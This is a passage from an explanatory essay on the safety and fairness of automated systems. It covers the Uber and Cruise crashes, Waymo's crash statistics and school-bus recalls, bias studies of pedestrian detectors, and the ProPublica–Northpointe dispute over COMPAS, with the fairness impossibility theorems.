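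Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up, which makes for a smoother ride. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph if it had started braking under that limit 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber later raised the limit fourfold. With the higher limit and no pause, the car would have hit her at about 23 mph.

The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again one second before it. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. It also pointed to research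 showing that people are very poor at watching an automated system for failures, and that they get worse at it the more rarely the system fails.

### Faults and decisions

The failure was partly technical. The software discarded its record of Herzberg's movements, which benefited no one. Uber corrected this after the crash, and in Uber's own simulation the newer software recognised her 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

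The lack of any provision for people crossing outside crosswalks is harder to classify. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians, and Uber trained operators for these encounters. The company therefore knew of the hazard and left it largely to the operator.

The one-second pause was a decision about acceptable risk, because it put people in the road in more danger in return for fewer needless emergency stops. Uber had some reason to worry about such stops. In the 18 months before Herzberg's death, its cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say how many of these followed needless braking. It accepted that a pause might be technically reasonable in a system still under development, but found that the ban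 on hard braking when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk.

The pause would have mattered less if Uber had kept other protections:

- Volvo's own emergency braking was off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming perfect sensors, and its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. Uber and Volvo had regarded the two systems as incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. After the crash, Uber changed its radars' frequency and left Volvo's system on.
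- Each car used to carry two employees. Uber went down to one about five months before the crash, which let it put more cars on the road.
- A camera filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings.

When Uber resumed testing, it removed the pause and reported no increase in false alarms. But it had also lowered its maximum speed from 45 mph to 25. A slower car gives the software more time to check what is ahead, so lower speeds can reduce both misses and false alarms. They also make journeys longer, or in Uber's case development slower, and somebody has to decide how much delay to accept.

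A technical fault and a company decision also combined in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, when a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian underneath it for about 20 feet (6 metres). The software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and Cruise had decided beforehand that a car should pull over after a side impact instead of staying where it was.

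Cruise's first report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, left out the dragging. California suspended the company's permits for driverless cars later that month. In 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The omission was dishonest. It did not add to the woman's injuries, but it was dangerous to others, because a regulator that does not know a car has dragged someone cannot judge whether to keep such cars off the road.

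### What the crash figures show

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports that they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, about 3 instead of about 58. It also reports 93% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian, 7 instead of 93.

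The researchers build the human benchmark from police reports and estimates of how far people drive in the same counties. They include only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo uses, leaving out freeways. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most, because denser districts tend to have more crashes. They also raise the number of injury crashes to account for the roughly 32% that people do not report to the police. Without this last correction, the benchmark would be about 63 pedestrian injury crashes instead of 93, and Waymo's figure would still be 89% lower than that.

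Waymo's research programme produced the benchmark and the main studies, although peer-reviewed journals published them and anyone can download the data. The reinsurer Swiss Re led a separate study of insurance claims in collaboration with Waymo. Quartz reports that critics want more independent evaluations, and that analysts point out that there have been few severe crashes and that the cars drive only on mapped city roads. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths alone.

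The figures also do not cover freeways, where Waymo has driven much less. In 2026 the company recalled 3,871 vehicles because, according to NHTSA, the software could drive them into closed freeway construction zones at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a remedy.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison using crash reports that companies had filed from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed duplicates and bumps too slight for a reasonable person to report to the police. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that, over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of the remaining crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes.

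Waymo's rate for all reportable crashes was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but the sample was small. The method also depends on the researchers' judgement of what people would report. They could not calculate a rate for Cruise or any other company, because only Waymo discloses how far its cars drive without a human. The institute's president, David Harkey, said that Waymo's cars were safer than human drivers on a limited scale, but that the current data collection system was not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

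Even so, the two comparisons use different methods and reach similar results for injuries. Together they are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure far fewer people per mile than average drivers do on the streets Waymo serves.

### A child and some school buses

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The child had run into the road from behind a large SUV. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child. Waymo also said that in its model of the crash, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

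Waymo's comparison concerns how soon a driver brakes once the child appears, but much also depends on how fast the driver was already going. According to the preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the crash happened in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet after the end of a zone with a 15 mph limit. Braking with a given force over a given distance reduces the square of a car's speed by a fixed amount. Here the car slowed from about 17 mph to 6 mph, a reduction of 17² − 6² = 253, which is enough to stop a car travelling at up to 15.9 mph. If the car had still been going 15 mph, the same braking would probably have stopped it just short of the child.

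This does not show that 17 mph was too fast, since the law allowed 25. But even a fully attentive driver can go too fast for a street full of children. The NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opens an investigation into whether the car exercised "appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby.

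Waymo's cars have also driven past stopped school buses, which is illegal throughout the United States when the bus's red lights are flashing. By December 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 cases. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) describes one in which a student was still in the road. Waymo said that nobody had been injured.

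In the NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that some cars had stopped or begun to stop for a school bus, then moved on before the bus had switched off its lights or withdrawn its stop arm. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* (2025) quotes the reason. Waymo had designed its software not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses, so a car waiting for a bus could drive past to get out of its way. Stopping for school buses and not holding them up were both sensible objectives, but in this situation the car acted on the wrong one.

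Waymo updated the software in November 2025 and filed the recall in December. After the district recorded another violation, it asked Waymo to limit its service when children travel to and from school. The district's police chief told CNN that Waymo disagreed with the district's risk assessment and declined, as Wilkins (2025) reports in *Waymo’s Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses*.

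The NTSB is investigating the Austin incidents, including one on 12 January 2026. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

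### Three standards for "safe enough"

People who call a self-driving car safe enough may mean that it is safer than the average driver, that it is safer than a careful driver, or that it poses no unreasonable risk. Waymo's record shows how the answers can differ:

| Standard | The child in Santa Monica | The school buses |
|---|---|---|
| Safer than the average driver | Met, because one minor injury hardly changes a very low rate | Met, because violations that injure nobody do not affect the rate |
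| Safer than a careful driver | Disputed, because the car braked quickly but a careful driver might have approached more slowly | Not met, because a careful driver waits for the bus |
| No unreasonable risk | Depends on whether driving more slowly would have been worth the delay | Probably not met, because waiting costs very little |

The average driver is a low benchmark because the average includes people who are drunk, drowsy or looking at their phones. Suppose careful drivers have 1 crash per million miles, while careless drivers account for a tenth of all miles and crash ten times as often per mile. The average is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 crashes per million miles. A self-driving car with 1.5 crashes per million miles would crash 21% less often than the average driver but 50% more often than a careful one.

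The case for this standard is that delay also leads to deaths. Waymo cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which introducing self-driving cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. The standard's weakness is that it applies only to totals, so a company could meet it while leaving an easily removable danger to children in place.

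The careful driver is closer to what the law demands of people. Arizona requires drivers to exercise "due care" to avoid hitting pedestrians, and someone who drove past a stopped school bus could not excuse it by pointing to years without a crash. But nobody has good figures for how far people drive while sober and attentive, so researchers cannot calculate a careful driver's crash rate as they do the average driver's. Waymo's cars would probably still compare well, because their crash rate is so far below the average. The standard is more demanding when regulators apply it to each situation. Machines and people make different mistakes, so a regulator that banned any car that ever did worse than a careful person might keep a fleet off the road that would save many lives.

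The standard of "no unreasonable risk" takes account of what people would have to give up to reduce a danger. A 1966 American law requires vehicle standards to protect the public against "unreasonable risk", and Waymo applies a similar test before it releases new software. It is difficult to decide which risks are reasonable. In a hypothetical case, driving at 10 mph near schools adds one minute to each of a million trips a year and spares one child a broken leg. Tests and records could establish both figures, but not whether the broken leg matters more than about 16,700 hours of passengers' time.

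An economist might try to measure this too, using what people pay to reduce risks to themselves, for instance by buying safer cars. Such figures help keep decisions consistent, but they describe how people trade their own money for their own safety. In this case, the passengers would save the time and the child would break a leg. Using the figures here assumes that the passengers' convenience may count against the child's safety at the same rate, which is a moral claim.

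More data would not settle which of the three standards is right, because people who agreed on every crash rate could still disagree about what a company owes to pedestrians. Waymo partly accepts this. It says that its crash comparisons are not meant to establish what level of safety is reasonable, and that it uses a separate process to judge whether its cars are safe enough before releasing them. Someone still has to choose the criteria for acceptable risk used in that process.

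This weakens the argument that safety failures concern only means while fairness failures concern ends. Still, engineers can identify some safety failures without making a moral judgement. Once a regulator has required cars to wait for school buses, whether they do so is a question of fact. And a fault such as the lost record of Herzberg's movements counts against a car under any of the three standards.

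### Trolley problems

Much public discussion of the ethics of self-driving cars has been about rarer choices. In the trolley problem, which goes back to the philosopher Philippa Foot, the driver of a runaway tram can either carry on and kill five people or turn onto another track and kill one. In one version for self-driving cars, the brakes fail and the car must either hit several pedestrians or swerve into a barrier and kill its passenger. The Moral Machine, an online experiment whose results appeared in 2018, collected about 40 million answers to such dilemmas. People generally preferred to save more lives over fewer and the young over the old, though the strength of these preferences varied between countries.

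Critics usually object that such dilemmas distract from the risks that designers set every day. In the dilemmas, the car's software can identify everyone involved and predict exactly what each manoeuvre will do to them. Uber's software did not even classify Herzberg as a pedestrian, let alone estimate her age. A car that detects people early enough to choose between them can also usually brake. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich has argued for looking instead at mundane situations, such as a car approaching a crosswalk with a limited view.

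Defenders of trolley problems can fairly answer that simplified cases help people work out principles that also bear on ordinary driving, such as whether a car may put its passengers ahead of people outside it. But an engineer cannot use a principle about deaths that are certain to decide how many needless emergency stops to accept to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of hitting someone. Designers have to make that decision for every car they put on the road, including cars that will never face a choice between two groups of people.

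## Unequal protection: when a safety failure is also a fairness failure

A crash rate is an average, so it can fall while some people face more danger than before. If a car's software fails to detect children more often than adults, hitting a child is a safety failure, and the difference may also be unfair to children as a group. Since 2019, researchers have looked for such differences by testing pedestrian detectors, the programs that find people in camera images, on pictures of streets.

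### Skin tone, age and sex

*Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) compared how well eight detectors found lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people in driving images from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. A detector draws a box around each person it finds, and the researchers measured how much each box overlapped with one drawn by a human. They scored the detectors by average precision, which rises when a detector finds more people and falls when it gives false alarms. When a box had to overlap by at least 75% to count, the average score was 67.1% for lighter-skinned people and 55.9% for darker-skinned people. When 50% was enough, the scores were 92.0% and 91.4%. So the detectors apparently found both groups about equally well, but drew less accurate boxes around darker-skinned people.

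The sample was small, with 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people. Wilson and colleagues calculated that testing a detector on 100 people could establish its score only to within 17 percentage points. At night the gap reversed, but the night images included only 15 darker-skinned people.

The training images contained about 3.5 times as many lighter-skinned people as darker-skinned people. When the researchers tripled the weight of errors on darker-skinned people during training, one detector's score on a strict accuracy measure rose from 53.5% to 58.3% for that group and from 59.8% to 63.4% for lighter-skinned people. This narrowed the gap from 6.3 to 5.1 percentage points.

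Evidence of a gap by age is much stronger. Brandao (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, found that all 24 of the best methods on a standard benchmark missed children more often than adults. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, then tested eight more recent detectors on 8,311 images, most of them from European cities. These are the average miss rates, meaning the share of people in the images whom the detectors failed to find:

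| Group | All images | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 43.9% | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Adults | 23.8% | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Women | 21.5% | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Men | 20.3% | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Darker skin | 29.7% | 27.2% | 44.0% |
| Lighter skin | 30.2% | 27.3% | 47.2% |

The images showed only 591 children, against 19,524 adults, but the age gap was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children because smaller figures contain less visual detail. The detectors missed women and men at almost the same rate by day, but at night six of the eight missed women significantly more often than men.

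The differences by skin tone were not significant on average. King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023) reported a gap of about 7.5%, with darker-skinned people missed more often, based on an earlier version of the study. In the revised paper, the gap is 0.44 percentage points, and lighter-skinned people were missed slightly more often.

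The gap between a detector's miss rates for adults and children is a poor guide to which detector to buy. In Li and colleagues' results, CSP missed 37.7% of adults and 50.4% of children, a gap of about 13 points. Cascade R-CNN missed 5.1% of adults and 26.6% of children, a gap of about 21 points. A carmaker that chose CSP for its smaller gap would get a detector that misses nearly twice as many children.

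### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later studies have also looked at differences in posture, clothing and disability. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. At a moderate confidence setting, the detectors missed 22.5% of people on average. The miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people standing with their legs together than for people with their legs apart or knees bent. It was 3.0 points higher for people seen from the side than for people facing the car, even though people seen from the side are often crossing in front of it. Hiding part of the lower body raised the miss rate by about 21 points, compared with 12 for the upper body. Cascade R-CNN had the lowest miss rate and the smallest gaps between groups.

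Khoshkdahan and colleagues treat these differences as matters of fairness. But everyone stands side-on to traffic sometimes, so a detector that does badly with side views puts no particular group at a disadvantage, and this looks like only a safety failure. Poor detection of people whose legs are hidden is a less clear case, because a parked car hides more of a child than of an adult.

A newer detector, YOLO11, showed little difference by skin tone. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) found that it detected about 82% to 83% of people across the groups compared, and did slightly better for darker skin. The test used general photographs rather than driving scenes.

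IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes track tests of ordinary 2023 cars with automatic emergency braking, which is meant to brake when a human driver fails to. Researchers drove each car at 25 mph towards a dummy crossing the track in the dark or under street lighting. A Subaru avoided the dummy in every run but one. A Honda and a Mazda hit it in 84% and 88% of runs, and neither slowed at all when the dummy wore reflective strips like those on road workers' clothes. Earlier IIHS research found that such systems reduce pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but make almost no difference on dark roads. A road worker on a night shift may therefore get little benefit from a technology that makes pedestrians safer on average.

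A car can also detect someone and still treat them worse than others. Some researchers want to use language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, to make driving decisions. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four such models written descriptions of 3,157 scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross, and asked whether the car should stop. They then added a detail about the pedestrian and asked again. One model, Qwen-3, chose to stop for 92% of pedestrians when the description gave no sex, but for 61% when it called the pedestrian female. When the pedestrian was paralysed, it chose to stop only 10% of the time. Llama-3.1 stopped for paralysed people 95% of the time, compared with at least 99.6% for every other disability status tested. GPT-4o almost always stopped.

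GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other three models are small, so newer or larger models may do better. The test also involved no car. But this failure has a different cause from a detector missing a child. Qwen-3 was given the information that someone was paralysed, which a careful driver would have used to wait longer. More pictures of children might help a detector, whereas Yoldas and colleagues suggest removing personal details before the driving model receives them. Human drivers are not a neutral standard. Yoldas and colleagues also cite an American study in which Black pedestrians waited 32% longer for a driver to yield.

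### From images to cars on the road

Tests of research detectors on images do not show how often a deployed robotaxi fails to detect a pedestrian. Most robotaxis also have lidar and radar. Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness affects it much less than it affects a camera, although a small body still reflects fewer laser pulses. A car also gets many images a second, so it may detect a person in one image after missing them in the last. But detecting a person is not enough to avoid a crash. Uber's car detected Elaine Herzberg more than five seconds before hitting her.

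Jie Zhang, a co-author of both *Bias Behind the Wheel* and the study of language models, told King's College London that carmakers do not publish details of their detection software. Zhang was still "quite sure" that it had the same problems, because carmakers usually build on the same open-source systems. This suspicion is reasonable, but it is not based on measurements of the carmakers' own software. Crash records cannot settle the question yet either, because Waymo's seven pedestrian injury crashes are too few for a useful comparison of children with adults.

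According to Futurism, internal documents seen by The Intercept indicated that Cruise's robotaxis became worse at identifying children while the company was trying to fix the problem. Cruise temporarily ran fewer cars during the day, when more children are about. No Cruise car was known to have hit a child. The company admitted an error that made its cars lose track of children, said it had fixed the error, and called part of the account inaccurate.

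### When the total falls and children lose

In a hypothetical city of 900,000 adults and 100,000 children, self-driving cars replace human drivers. The cars react faster than people but are worse at noticing small pedestrians. The city could instead leave the streets around schools to human drivers at the start and end of the school day.

| | Adults injured per year | Children injured per year | Total |
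|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Self-driving cars everywhere | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| Self-driving cars, except near schools at school times | 30 | 9 | 39 |

Under human drivers, adults and children run the same risk of 10 injuries a year per 100,000 people. With self-driving cars everywhere, total injuries fall by 65%, but the rate for children rises by half to 15, while the rate for adults falls to 2.2. The ratio between the two rates is almost 7, far above the limit of 5/4 that Varshney and Alemzadeh proposed.

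The children have a complaint whatever that ratio is, because five more of them get hurt each year than before. They could object to this even if they knew nothing about the adults. They also have a comparative complaint, because the adults get all the benefit of a change that makes children less safe.

Giving extra weight to children's injuries does not easily capture the objection. If one child's injury counts as much as w adult injuries, human drivers do 90 + 10w units of harm and self-driving cars do 20 + 15w. Human drivers do less harm only if w is more than 14. Someone who thinks 14 is far too high may still object to the change.

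The choice is less stark in the third row. Suppose that near schools at those times, human drivers would injure 12 adults and 6 children a year, and self-driving cars 2 adults and 12 children. Keeping the cars away would add 10 adult injuries a year and prevent 6 injuries to children. This is worth doing if a child's injury counts for more than about 1.7 adult injuries, which many people would accept. School districts in several states have asked Waymo for a similar restriction after its cars passed stopped school buses, as HotHardware's *Waymo Robotaxi Hits Child Near School, Triggering Federal Probe* reports.

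It also matters that the group made worse off is children, because they will benefit from the cars as adults. Someone who spends 16 years as a child and 60 as an adult in this city would have a lifetime risk of about 760 injuries per 100,000 people with human drivers, and about 370 with self-driving cars everywhere. Nearly everyone gains over a whole life, though that is little comfort to a child who is badly hurt at seven. If the cars instead endangered people with darker skin, the same people would be worse off every year of their lives.

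### Net risk and the cost of delay

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued for years against judging self-driving cars by net risk alone. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) agree that the cars should do less harm overall than human drivers, but argue that this is not enough. They imagine that road deaths fall by half and every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. They also quote another researcher's example, in which self-driving cars lead to 1,000 fewer deaths among car occupants but 100 more among pedestrians.

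They have several reasons for wanting more than a good total:

- The public is unlikely to accept a shift of risk onto an identifiable group, particularly a vulnerable one such as children, road workers or people with disabilities. A 2020 report for the European Commission recommended that no category of road user should face more risk than before, even if the total falls.
- Saving lives elsewhere does not excuse a driver who runs a red light and kills someone, and Koopman and Widen would apply the same rule to a computer.
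- A good total can hide a bad component. If new cars come with automatic emergency braking and most old ones lack it, the new cars could have fewer crashes even though their self-driving software made them more dangerous.
- Early figures are uncertain. American drivers cause roughly one death per 74 million miles, and when Koopman and Widen wrote, robotaxi companies were claiming perhaps one to three million miles each.

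The last reason has become somewhat weaker as Waymo's mileage has grown, at least for injuries. The other reasons would still apply even if everyone knew the exact totals.

The main reply is that delay also hurts people. In the imaginary city, for each year without self-driving cars, five fewer children are injured but 70 more adults are. Those adults are harder to picture because nobody can say which of them the new cars would have saved. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* applies similar reasoning to the Santa Monica crash, treating it as a test of whether the technology reduces harm and not simply as proof that it failed. Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, answers that any driver should have taken extra care with schoolchildren nearby.

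A further problem with a rule that no group may become less safe is that what it forbids depends on which system came first. If the city already had self-driving cars, the rule would also forbid going back to human drivers, since adults would become less safe. It therefore protects whatever distribution of risk already exists, even an unfair one. The Commission's report partly avoids this problem by also suggesting that cars adapt their behaviour to reduce existing inequalities.

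Koopman's argument is most persuasive when a company could repair the fault or restrict where its cars go. The company can then protect children by spending money or giving up some business, without having to choose between children and adults. The argument is weaker if neither is possible, because somebody has to explain to the 70 adults why they should bear a risk that the city could have removed.

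### The four views on the same case

On the view that safety and fairness are separate properties, self-driving cars make the city safer and less fair. As in the earlier comparison of two braking systems, protecting adults less would narrow the gap without protecting anyone better. But danger and unfairness are more closely connected here than weakness and ugliness are in a bridge, because the unfairness consists in exposing children to more danger. Better detection of small people could reduce both.

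Under the broad-safety view, the children's injuries count as harm, but if its supporters measure safety only by total harm, the change looks like a complete success. They can report the risk to each group separately, and may even require that no group becomes less safe. Such a requirement uses only safety figures, but they would adopt it because of a belief about who should bear the risk.

People who treat safety as part of ethics can object both that the cars harm children and that they distribute danger unjustly. In *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), several experts discussed protecting vulnerable people as a matter of fairness, so the two objections overlap in practice. Treating safety as part of ethics does not determine how to weigh these objections against the 70 adults.

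Whether the cars are beneficial in Russell's sense depends on what people want and how much each person's wishes count. If we count only each person's wish to avoid injury, the cars are a great benefit. But many adults would accept some extra risk themselves to protect children, and counting that preference could favour keeping the cars away from schools. The children's protection would then depend on how much adults happen to care about them.

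Describing the case in terms of fairness alone would leave out how much harm the cars do. If better cars injured only 4 adults and 3 children a year, a child's risk would still be almost seven times an adult's. But the cars would injure 7 people a year instead of 35, and children would be much safer than they were with human drivers.

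## Risk scores: can better engineering remove unfairness?

Software that detects small pedestrians better can protect children without endangering adults. A more accurate risk score can also help every group, but it still makes errors, and someone has to decide how to distribute them among groups. That choice has been the central issue in the dispute over COMPAS, the score that ProPublica investigated in 2016.

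### The COMPAS score

Northpointe, now called Equivant, made COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). According to ProPublica, the main scores come from 137 questions, which are either answered by defendants or filled in from their criminal records. The questions cover topics such as earlier arrests, work, housing, drug use, personality, and crime among friends and family, but not race. Northpointe told ProPublica some of the factors in its formula but kept the calculations secret, so defendants cannot check how their answers produced their scores.

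Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Defendants awaiting trial get separate scores for the risk of a new offence, of violence and of failing to appear in court. American courts use such scores when they set bail, sentence people and consider parole. Broward County, Florida, mainly uses COMPAS to help decide whom to release before trial, though the judge makes the decision.

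### What ProPublica found

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people scored in Broward County in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 scored before trial. They then matched the scores to court and jail records by name and date of birth. They counted people as reoffending if police arrested them for a new offence within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date.

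To measure errors, they treated a medium or high score as a prediction of rearrest. They had enough information on 7,214 people, including 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No rearrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No rearrest, medium or high score (false positive) | 805 | 349 |
| Rearrest, low score (false negative) | 532 | 461 |
| Rearrest, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |
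| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |

The false positive rate, the share of people who were not rearrested but had received a medium or high score, was almost twice as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The false negative rate, the share of people who were rearrested but had received a low score, was much higher for white defendants. Overall, the score's errors overstated the danger posed by Black defendants and understated the danger posed by white defendants.

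Differences in criminal history explain only part of the gap. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) looked only at defendants who were not rearrested. The odds of a medium or high score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Adjusting for age, sex, number of earlier offences and seriousness of the charge reduced the ratio to 1.7.

### Northpointe's reply

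Northpointe replied that ProPublica had chosen the wrong test. It argued that a judge does not yet know whether a defendant will reoffend, so the test should be whether a score indicates the same risk for Black and white defendants. On this test, COMPAS did about equally well for both races. Police rearrested 63% of the Black defendants with medium or high scores and 59% of the white ones. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, found an even closer match among defendants who scored 7. Police rearrested 61% of the Black defendants with that score and 60% of the white ones.

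A risk score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score have the same chance of rearrest whatever their group. Predictive parity requires that people labelled high-risk be rearrested at the same rate in each group. A calibrated score can still fail this requirement, for instance if a larger share of one group's high-risk members have scores of 9 or 10.

ProPublica and Northpointe agreed on the arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* points out that both could also appeal to the principle that courts should treat like cases alike. Northpointe counts people with the same score as like cases, while ProPublica counts people who go on to behave in the same way. In *What About Applied Fairness?*, Sylvester and Raff (2018) describe the dispute as a choice between two definitions of fairness rather than a question of whether the score is fair.

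Critics have also questioned ProPublica's data and methods:

- Some records belonged to the wrong person because of misspelt names or wrong dates of birth. ProPublica checked 400 cases and found this error in 3.75% of them.
- Some critics thought that a score of 5 was too low to count as a prediction of rearrest. But Chouldechova found that large gaps in the error rates remained with a higher cut-off. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 and above, Black defendants were three times as likely as white ones to be false positives.
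- *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identifies a more serious mistake. ProPublica left out people with less than two years of records if they had stayed out of trouble, but kept such people if police had rearrested them. This raised the apparent rate of rearrest to 45%, when it should have been about 36%.

The last mistake also inflated the 63% and 59% figures in Northpointe's favour, because the sample contained too many reoffenders. It had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated only from people with the same outcome.

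### Why the error rates differ

Chouldechova showed that the gap in error rates follows from arithmetic. Take a group of N people and let p be its base rate, the share who reoffend. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of people with a high-risk label who reoffend, and let FNR be the false negative rate. Then:

1. pN people reoffend, and the score correctly labels p(1 − FNR)N of them as high-risk.
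2. These correct labels make up a share PPV of all high-risk labels. The number of false positives is therefore p(1 − FNR)N × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
3. (1 − p)N people do not reoffend. Dividing the false positives by this number gives the false positive rate, FPR:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose that PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.35 in two groups of 1,000 people:

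| | Base rate of 50% | Base rate of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| Correct high-risk labels | 325 | 260 |
| False positives | 217 | 173 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

Nobody has to intend this result. The group with the higher base rate gets more high-risk labels, and a fixed share of those labels are wrong. It also has fewer people who do not reoffend, so a larger share of them are wrongly labeled high-risk. In ProPublica's data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. The actual gap in false positives was wider than in this example because COMPAS also labeled a larger share of white reoffenders low-risk.

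A county could equalise the false positive rates by labelling fewer people in the first group as high-risk. If PPV stayed at 0.6, that group's miss rate would have to rise from 35% to 57%, so the score would miss 283 of the group's 500 reoffenders instead of 175. For Broward County, Chouldechova estimates that the miss rate for Black defendants would have to rise from 28% to about 70%.

The county could instead use a higher cut-off for the first group, so that a high-risk label indicated a greater chance of reoffending in that group than in the other. Chouldechova thinks this may be the best option in some cases. But the labels would then fail Northpointe's test, and judges who knew about the different cut-offs would have a reason to treat people with the same label differently by race.

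### The impossibility theorem

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that give a probability instead of a simple label. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of, say, 0.7, 70% reoffend.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in each group.
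- Balance for the positive class: people who do reoffend have the same average score in each group.

They showed that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. The main step is short. Let x be the average score of people who do not reoffend and y the average score of people who do. The two balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal its base rate, so that

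p = py + (1 − p)x

which rearranges to

p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y)

The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal too. The only exception is when everyone who reoffends has a score of 1 and everyone else has a score of 0, because x/(1 − y) is then 0/0 and does not restrict p.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it predicts almost perfectly or the base rates are almost equal. The theorem applies however the risk is estimated, so replacing the software with a judge who estimates each defendant's risk by intuition would not avoid the conflict.

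When base rates are equal, a county can satisfy all three conditions by giving everyone the same score, but that score would not help judges distinguish higher-risk defendants from lower-risk ones. A more informative score may still violate the balance conditions.

### What better prediction can do

The conflict does become smaller as prediction improves. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, worked out by how much. They measure accuracy by the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, which is 1 for a person who reoffends and 0 for anyone else. A score of 0.7 for someone who reoffends has a squared error of 0.09. For any score that is calibrated over the whole population:

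imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × (group's share of reoffenders − group's share of everyone else)

The left-hand side is a weighted sum of the amounts by which the score violates the balance conditions and calibration. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget". In ProPublica's table, Black defendants make up 66% of the people police rearrested and 55% of the rest, a difference of about 12 percentage points. If a score had a mean squared error of 0.22, the budget would be about 0.026, and halving the error would halve the budget.

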